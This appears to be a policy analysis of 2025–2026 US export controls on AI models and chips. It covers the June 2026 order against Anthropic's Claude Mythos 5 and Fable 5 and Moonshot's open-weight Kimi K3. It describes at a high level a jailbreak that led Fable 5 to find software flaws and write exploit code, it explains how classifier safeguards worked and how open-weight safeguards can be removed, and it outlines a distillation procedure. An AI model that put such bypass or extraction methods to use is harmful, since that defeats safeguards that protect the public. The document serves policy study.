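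That choice is easier to defend for a trade rule than for a safety rule, because a model that can help a non-expert make a biological weapon does not become safer when a newer model is better at it. But a threshold that fell every year would soon cover models that many small companies can train, and it would not affect weights already in circulation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. If that gap persists, even a perfectly enforced control on closed weights would delay the general spread of an ability by about a year.

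Training compute is therefore most useful for deciding which models to test. The EU AI Act also uses it, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. It is much weaker as the main basis for refusing a licence, because an official cannot tell from it what the recipient could do with the model.

### How the rule ended

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the licence requirements. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the Trump administration official in charge of the bureau, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the decision followed protests from industry and US partners, and that the bureau promised a replacement. The text of the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

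On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which it says "has never been enforced", and introduced new controls on chips. Morrison Foerster confirms that the rescission removed entry 4E091, although some older provisions on chips remain.

Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This closes a gap in the earlier controls, which restricted the sale of chips to such companies but let them rent the same chips over the internet. The limit on remote computing does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Exporters also need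 licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the recipient belongs to a US company and the exporter reports the sale.

The rule counts computing power as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For 16-bit numbers, the limit is 7.5×10^17 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a customer would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The new limit is therefore low enough to affect companies that only want to run an advanced model or train a much smaller one.

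Chips are in some ways easier to control than weights. They are physical objects that few companies can make, a large training run needs thousands of them, and nobody can copy one over the internet. But a control on chips does not protect the weights of a finished American model. Someone who steals them avoids the whole cost of training and needs only enough chips to run the model. Controls on weights address this second way of getting a capable model, and the bureau's earlier rule had used both kinds of control.

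The bureau removed 4E091 together with most of a large and unpopular rule, and described this as formalising the decision of May 2025, so the removal should not be read as a finding that weights are ordinary software or need no control. The episode does not show that controls on weights work either, since nobody ever enforced this one. Weights are still not entirely outside export law, because governments can control unlisted software and technology intended for certain weapons or military uses, as SIPRI explains. Before the bureau deleted the entry, the US government had also used another method to require licences for two named models, in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

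## The June 2026 order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. Ordinary users never received the weights, so the order raised the question of whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to a hosted model and gets an answer. The 2025 control on weights had not raised this question because it did not cover hosted models.

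### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on June 9 and described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests. The classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and apparent distillation attempts, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 did not reroute cybersecurity requests this way, and only partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

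Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). "Foreign person" includes companies incorporated outside the US and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff in California. It took effect at once, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

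| Date | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Project Glasswing partners | The public |
| June 12 | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26 | Approved US companies and federal agencies, about 100 in all | Nobody |
| July 1 | Approved US organisations, with others under discussion | The public |

Quartz (2026) gives the figure of about 100. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's June 26 letter lifting the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

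Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The department knew who would receive Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would end up with the wrong people (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

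### The disputed security concern

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter, so the public record consists mostly of statements by the two sides. Both agree that the trouble began with a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one.

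*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and ordered the export control only after the company refused. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

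On the published evidence, this argument about marginal risk is a good one, especially since the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

But a jailbreak, like a capability test, shows only the minimum that a determined person could achieve. The model behind Fable's safeguards was the same one that Anthropic gave to vetted defenders as Mythos 5. In brief testing before the release, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Nobody had found a complete one by the end of June, but Anthropic thinks somebody probably will eventually. A government could reasonably have worried more about future jailbreaks than about the one it had seen.

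Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. It also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department's experts thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had apparently prompted the order.

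### The provisions that Lutnick cited

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain customers in China, often before publishing a wider rule. The department does not have to consult the public before sending one.

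Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

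Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the first ground, because the models' reported abilities would interest a foreign intelligence service. But the law firm considers it unprecedented to use that ground for a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world. Lutnick could have answered that a Chinese agency can open an account through a company in Canada. The bureau had used similar reasoning about third countries when it controlled weights in 2025. But the letter did not include this argument or identify any military intelligence use for the models.

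A licence requirement must also apply to an item. Lutnick named the two models, but "model" could mean the weights, the answers the model produces or the use of the running system, and the legal case differs for each.

### The weights as the item

Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit, because they are the technology itself. The bureau had classified them as technology in 2025, in the unenforced entry 4E091. But a control on weights would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers.

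The order would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. The 2025 rule had exempted the permanent staff of American companies, but the order covered them for its first two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the fault.

The order also covered deemed exports, which are releases of technology or source code, but not object code, to foreign people inside the United States. Weights are not source code, so this part of the order makes sense only if the department regarded a model as technology.

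The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before regulators were considering language models. The firm adds that the department had never before treated a whole AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item.

### Answers as technology

Suppose someone in a restricted country gets an American model to write the design of a missile guidance system. The regulations define technology by its content, as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that it therefore makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote the design.

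The article reports a test by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an expert on the separate US rules for arms exports. The institute asked models from four leading American developers for information about several categories of weapons, without trying to get round any safeguards. In at least one category, every model produced something that the rules would probably control. Nobody built anything to check whether the information was correct, so the test shows that the legal problem exists but provides little evidence of how dangerous the answers were.

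On this theory, the exporter is the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access. A company can be liable in civil law for an illegal export even if it was not at fault, so it could not escape that liability by showing that a user had tricked the model. The exclusion for published information would not always help either, because a model can combine scattered public facts into instructions that nobody has published, and an answer to one user is not a publication.

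Complying would be very difficult. An expert may need hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled, and the answer depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. A model that gave only clearly permitted answers would refuse many engineers and students.

The theory could justify blocking certain kinds of answer, but it defends the June order less convincingly, because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone develop or use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that future answers do not exist yet, so someone who can use the model has at most potential access to them.

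The theory is also hard to apply to cybersecurity. Much of the reported behaviour was finding flaws, and in 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted vulnerability disclosure from their control on technology for intrusion software. The rules would more easily cover working attack code. But Fable's classifiers flagged no requests in more than 95% of early users' sessions.

### Access and the meaning of release

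If neither the weights nor the answers can support such a broad order, the department has to argue that access itself is an export. For a user abroad, the usual test is whether a company has sent or taken an item out of the United States. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau has historically not counted foreigners' remote use of software hosted on an American server as an export, provided they cannot download the software and do not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. The bureau took this position in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026.

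For a foreign user in California, the question is whether Anthropic has released technology. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, so briefly seeing an item, or having a theoretical chance to examine it, is not necessarily enough. For instance, a visitor who glances at a machine on a factory tour has not necessarily learned how to build one.

Someone who uses Fable sees even less, because the weights, architecture and source code are hidden. On this reading, a foreign engineer who works directly with the weights receives a release, but a foreign student who asks Fable to correct an essay does not.

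The department's best reply is that a rival can use distillation, training its own model on answers collected from Anthropic's, and that those answers may together convey much of what makes the weights valuable. Anthropic's own conduct supports this argument, since it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models this way, and it built one of Fable's classifiers to stop them.

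The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing access to a model with access to object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously work back from it to source code. If that possibility does not make sharing a copy of a program count as a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of laborious extraction should make access to a model count as one, since the user receives no copy of the model.

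Distillation differs from reverse engineering, which reveals how a particular program works. Distillation produces a different model with similar abilities and reveals none of the original weights. It is an even weaker example of release because the copier still has not seen the technology. Officials worry anyway because a foreign government would care more about the abilities than about the weights.

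Even so, distillation takes a huge number of questions, and a provider can look for accounts that send them. Requiring a licence for a foreigner who asks one question goes far beyond what that danger justifies. The argument would also apply to nearly every hosted model. If the department accepted it, American AI companies would have been exporting their models to most of the world for years without anyone recognizing it as exporting.

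### The Berman Amendment and the Legion lawsuit

The president has other powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind many US sanctions. These cover many kinds of transactions, and the sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But the Berman Amendment stops the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films.

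Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no equivalent limit, so the amendment did not directly restrict the June order. The amendment would matter if the government tried to reach the same result through sanctions. A model's written answers look a lot like informational materials, but the Treasury's version of the exception covers materials that already exist, and a model writes its answer only after someone asks.

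The export regulations have their own exclusion for published software, and the Harvard Law Review essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on it. This seems doubtful, because the company had offered Fable to a very large number of people without giving any of them a copy.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Anthropic's Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed that the order exceeded both statutes and argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

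Anthropic restored access about a week later, and Legion dropped the case. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers complained that an agency could shut down commercial AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The case ended before any ruling, so it did not settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

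### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question by changing the statute. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still lists it there.

The U.S. House's *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control remote access as well as exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. If Anthropic's weights were a controlled item on a server in Virginia, the definition could cover a German using them from Berlin or while on holiday in California.

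Critics of the June order argue that the department lacked this power, because the House would otherwise have had no reason to pass a bill granting it. The bill suggests this but does not prove it, since legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about existing powers. The bill's supporters also had a different problem in mind, as Baker McKenzie (2026) quotes a House committee that welcomed the bill as a way to stop foreign adversaries from using American AI chips through cloud services.

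The bureau's later conduct supports the critics a little more. Its November 2026 rule controls the chips that go into a data centre and does not treat a customer's use of those chips as an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. If the bureau had been confident that remote use is an export, it could have controlled that use more directly.

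### Criticism of the process

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a release. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called in an essay for such a power and for protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company asked for a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts", and argued that the order did not meet that standard.

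Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House made similar complaints in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what standard the department had applied, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology.

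The lack of a published standard matters most to other developers, who cannot tell whether they will receive a similar letter about their next model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, describes the result as a licensing system that the government denies having, with rules that officials seem to make up as they go.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for licences, but the bureau can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval. Kessler would not confirm reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, and attributed the decision to the government's own evaluation of the risks. Kessler also doubted that more regulation would improve national security.

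This answers the objection about ordinary licensing practice. It does not clearly answer the House members' question about emerging technology, because the provision Lutnick cited is in a section of the act with its own procedure.

A better defence of the order is the need for speed. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks described, months of public consultation would have been reckless, and a detailed explanation might have helped attackers. But neither reason would stop the government from publishing a standard afterwards. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could use 0Y521, a temporary category in the regulations, to set out the technical characteristics that concern it, so that every developer would know what was restricted.

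Kessler pointed instead to a June 2 executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners to receive it first. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The voluntary system therefore depends partly on the threat of another letter. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an export order.

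### A new kind of item or an old kind of rule

Supporters of distinct controls can point out that the government treated a running model as a strategic item, which it has rarely done with software. The encryption rules of the 1990s restricted copies of programs, and a company that kept its program in the country needed no license. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that with a hosted model, "access to capability rather than possession of technology" crosses the border. Reddie doubts that rules designed for things can govern capabilities.

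Opponents can answer that the government needed no new law. Three days after the release, it used an existing power to take a leading model off the market, and within three weeks it had obtained better safeguards and a promise of cooperation. But the order worked because Anthropic complied at once and the only known lawsuit ended before a ruling, so its success is weak evidence that the power would survive in court.

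The order was also a poor fit for the danger. As an export control, it restricted access by nationality, but a jailbreak works for anyone who learns it. Under the order, Anthropic could have kept serving American criminals while locking out foreign researchers who worked to prevent misuse. Americans lost access only because the company could not check which users were American. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to find flaws in their own systems.

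Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, but the department treated them differently on June 26. It then allowed Fable to return after Anthropic improved a classifier. These decisions depended on who would use the model and on the safeguards around it, which supports Howard's argument that rules should apply to deployment. Such rules are practical for a hosted model because the provider can change its safeguards within weeks.

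The episode may also push customers towards models that no provider can switch off. Kahn reports that companies in Europe and the United States became more interested in open models because they had seen that access to an American model could end overnight. The most capable open models come from Chinese companies, and the Commerce Department could not use a letter to switch off copies people had already downloaded.

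## Kimi K3 and the release of weights that cannot be recalled

On July 27, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its largest language model, Kimi K3, for anyone to download. On many tests, K3 came close to Claude Fable 5, which a US order had kept off the market from mid-June until July 1. No government can withdraw K3 in the same way, because the copies are on other people's computers. The release therefore tests the third claim for distinct controls, that a copy of the weights transfers a model's capabilities and that nobody can recall the copy.

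### What Moonshot released and who can run it

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as the larger version of Llama 3. Moonshot AI's description of the model, *Kimi K3*, explains that much of the network consists of separate blocks of weights called "experts". The model uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so only about 104 billion weights take part in the calculation, which makes the model cheaper to run. But the next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all 2.8 trillion weights available.

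Moonshot stores the weights at about four bits each, which would come to 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the download is 1.56 terabytes, presumably because some parts need more precision. Downloading it takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

Few people own a computer that can run the model. Moonshot lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as suitable. Such a server has eight chips, with about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory in total. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a price index that put the cost of renting one B300 in late November at about $7.19 an hour, so eight would cost about $58 an hour. A company or an organised criminal group could afford that, though it is expensive for a hobby.

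Most users don't need their own server, because other companies host the model. Willison found seven providers on the day of the release, most of them charging Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens. Fable cost $50 for the same amount, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

Moonshot's licence requires a company that sells access to models, and whose group earns more than $20 million in any 12 months, to reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling the model "open weight" and not "open source". The licence gives Moonshot some power over large, lawful hosts, but it won't deter someone planning a crime.

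### How close K3 comes to closed models

Moonshot published scores on several dozen tests. These six show the range.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| FrontierSWE (difficult programming) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE-Marathon (very long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
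| CritPt (research physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a desktop computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

Moonshot took some of the scores from public leaderboards and measured others itself, often running K3 in the company's own scaffold. On SWE-Marathon, Fable's safeguards triggered a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered Fable's score. K3's lead on that test may therefore partly reflect its weaker safeguards.

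Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 57.1 on its general index, fourth in the world. In an announcement quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Moonshot admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

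K3 was further behind in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, jointly tested the hosted version after Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. CAISI (2026) published the results on July 23, four days before the weights came out.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open, June 2026) | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the 32-step simulated attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
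| Complete attacks in ten runs | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench flaws exploited for full control, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress towards an exploit. By that measure K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two earlier Chinese open models with closed ones on 70 short security tasks, allowing five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. The institute therefore estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

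The estimate depends on very few models. The true gap may also be slightly smaller, because the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. AISI also warned that the figure could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Claude Mythos Preview. K3 had not repeated it by July, at least for writing exploits. In separate tests, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found the best closed models clearly ahead on long operations, although K3 solved some tasks of a kind that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025.

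Open models can partly make up for this gap by being cheap. AISI estimated that one 100-million-token run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even one complete attack by K3 matters, because somebody with a private copy can keep trying, at least against a network without active defenders.

### What a developer loses on release

When researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards in June, Anthropic could switch the model off, train a new classifier and apply that classifier to every user. Moonshot can do the same on its own servers, but it cannot monitor downloaded copies, cut off someone who misuses one or make anyone install a corrected version. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the built-in safeguards.

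K3 had few effective safeguards to remove. CAISI reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the simulated network. A closed model can also have weak safeguards, but its provider can improve them later.

The same loss of control often appeals to lawful users. AISI points out that downloading a model gives them a stable base that no provider can change or withdraw. A downloaded model also lets safety researchers, including some at AISI, do work that requires the weights.

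### Open-source software and the problem of repair

Nobody can recall open-source software either, but its developers can fix a dangerous flaw and publish a new version, and people who install it are safe from that flaw. OpenBSD's maintainers, for example, could repair a flaw that had been in their system for 27 years. This works because the users are the people at risk, so they want the repair.

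A dangerous ability in a model mostly puts people other than its user at risk. Moonshot could publish a version of K3 that is worse at attacking networks, but a criminal would keep the old one. The same is true of an open-source program for breaking into computers, because attackers keep their existing copies even if its author deletes a feature. Whether the problem is a flaw that harms the user or a tool that harms somebody else therefore matters at least as much as whether the release is software or weights.

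Models are still harder to correct than ordinary software. The author of a hacking tool can find and delete the lines that perform an attack. To remove K3's ability to carry out the same attack, Moonshot would have to retrain the model and test whether the ability was gone, and the retraining could damage its ordinary programming skill.

Defenders can also fix the flaws that a model helps attackers exploit. If K3 helps an attacker exploit a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can remove the flaw, which makes every copy of K3 a little less dangerous to people who update. So being unable to recall a model's weights matters less when society can fix the things the model might be used to attack.

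### How distillation passes on a capability

Keeping weights secret does not fully protect a capability, because a competitor can train its own model on the secret model's answers, a method called distillation. Distillation of a hosted language model usually works as follows.

1. The competitor collects a large set of questions about the skills it wants.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers.
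3. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code in them or checking the results of calculations.
4. It fine-tunes its own model, the student, to predict each token of the remaining answers.
5. It tests the student and writes more questions about whatever the student still gets wrong.

In the fourth step, training reduces a penalty equal to −ln(p), where p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is 2.3 when p is 0.1, and falls to 0.1 if training raises p to 0.9. Over millions of answers, these small corrections push the student towards the teacher's way of solving problems, not just towards particular solutions.

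A developer that owns both the teacher and the student model can see the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, while an outsider usually sees only the token that the teacher picked. An outsider would need about 900 samples to estimate that a token has a 30% chance, with a margin of error of three percentage points. Student models can generalise from one question to another, so outsiders don't have to repeat every question 900 times, but they still tend to need a lot of answers.

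Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens at Fable's price, the whole set would cost about $1.6 million, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model. Anthropic added that distillation can be legitimate, since developers use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

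### The accusation against Moonshot

On July 22, before the weights were public, the White House science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation of Fable 5. The administration also accused the company of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad (Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026)). Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3. The State Department had already told its diplomats in April to draw attention to such practices by Chinese companies, including Moonshot (Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026)).

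Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new leading model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusation reckless and pointed out that copyright does not protect a model's output.

Xian's reply is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic first released Fable for three days from June 9, so Moonshot could have used it for about 18 days in the five weeks before the launch. That is far too little time to train a model of this size from scratch, but it might be enough to collect answers and add them in a last round of fine-tuning. Moonshot could also have learned from earlier Claude models, but none of this shows that it did either.

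The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weak results in cybersecurity and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. Distillation would explain the cybersecurity results fairly well, because Fable's classifiers sent cybersecurity questions to an older model, so Moonshot could have collected few of Fable's own answers on the subject. It does not explain the mathematics results. Moonshot may simply have put less effort into both subjects.

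On July 27, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusation was baseless and a double standard, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The claim about American companies has some support, since Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used an earlier Kimi model to generate early training data for its own model. But using an open model this way is different from opening thousands of false accounts to distill a model whose provider forbids it.

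Better evidence that distillation matters came in November, although it concerned another company. Sources told The Business Times that Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship, and one blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, losing access to answers from American models helped delay a major product. On November 23 the company released GLM-5.4. It says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. Blocking distillation may therefore slow a competitor without stopping it.

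A government that wants to keep a capability from spreading has to protect a model's answers as well as its weights. Protecting the answers is much harder, because a provider earns its money by selling them.

### Whether distillation is like reverse engineering

Software companies have long copied what each other's programs do. In the 1980s Phoenix Technologies wanted to reproduce the built-in program that started IBM's personal computers. One group of engineers studied IBM's program and wrote a description of its behaviour. A second group, which had not seen IBM's code, wrote a new program from the description. Other manufacturers could then sell computers that ran the same software as IBM's.

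Distillation resembles this method because the copier reproduces behaviour without taking the original code or weights. If competitors may do this with a program, it is hard to see why imitating a model should automatically count as theft. Using the false accounts is a separate wrong, much as obtaining IBM's program by fraud would be.

The parallel is incomplete, though, for anyone trying to control capabilities. Phoenix's engineers had to understand and describe each function before anybody could rebuild it. A company that distils a model can acquire skills that nobody on its staff understands, because the student model learns them mostly through training. Distillation is also less exact, since the student may fail on questions unlike those in its training set.

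IBM could not stop Phoenix's engineers from examining an IBM computer once Phoenix had bought it. The provider of a hosted model has more control, because a company distilling the model has to keep querying it, and the provider can watch for suspicious accounts and close them. A provider that publishes the weights gives up this control too, because anyone can then query a private copy as often as they like.

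### The marginal-risk test in 2024 and 2026

Much of the argument over open weights depends on what a release adds to existing dangers. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed six questions that anyone claiming a risk should answer. The table applies them to K3 and attacks on company networks.

| Question | An answer for K3 |
|---|---|
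| What is the threat? | A criminal group uses a private copy to break into a small company |
| How great is the risk without the model? | Already serious, because people do this by hand and GLM-5.2 was available to download |
| What defences exist without it? | Software updates, network monitoring and backups |
| What does the model add? | About six more steps of the simulated attack than GLM-5.2, and a complete attack in one run of ten |
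| How easily can defenders respond to the new risk? | They can look for flaws with closed models that are more capable |
| What is uncertain? | The test had no active defenders, and the testers examined only a few abilities |

The group reviewed existing studies of misuse in this way and found too little evidence to say how much open models added to most of the risks. NTIA reached a similar conclusion in July 2024. It recommended against restricting open weights at that time, but advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

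Both conclusions were reasonable for the models of 2024, none of which could have carried out the institute's simulated attack. The test still works, but the finding that evidence is lacking no longer holds for cybersecurity, because two governments measured K3's capabilities before its weights were public. The July assessment provides no evidence either way on biological weapons.

CAISI found the closed American models much more capable than K3, but it tested them with their outer safeguards switched off, and the public cannot use them that way. K3 may add a lot for criminals who can't get past a closed model's safeguards. Criminals who can get past them gain mainly privacy and a lower price from K3.

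The choice of baseline can also make a growing risk look small. Compared with GLM-5.2, which came out a month earlier, K3 added about six steps. If each later open model adds another six, each will also look like a modest change from what is already available. Regulators who compare each release only with the last one might approve all of them, even if they would never have approved the combined change. They could avoid this by also comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, or with a fixed level of ability.

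NTIA's advice depended on the United States being able to restrict a release if the evidence justified it, a weakness that was less obvious in 2024. The US government had evidence about K3 four days before the release, but the developer, Moonshot, was in Beijing. The evidence did not show that K3 was dangerous enough to justify stopping the release. If it had, the US government would have had to persuade Moonshot or the Chinese government to stop it.

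### The July debate over open weights

Reports in July suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter arguing that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and that targeted legal and commercial measures could deal with distillation. The letter also claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

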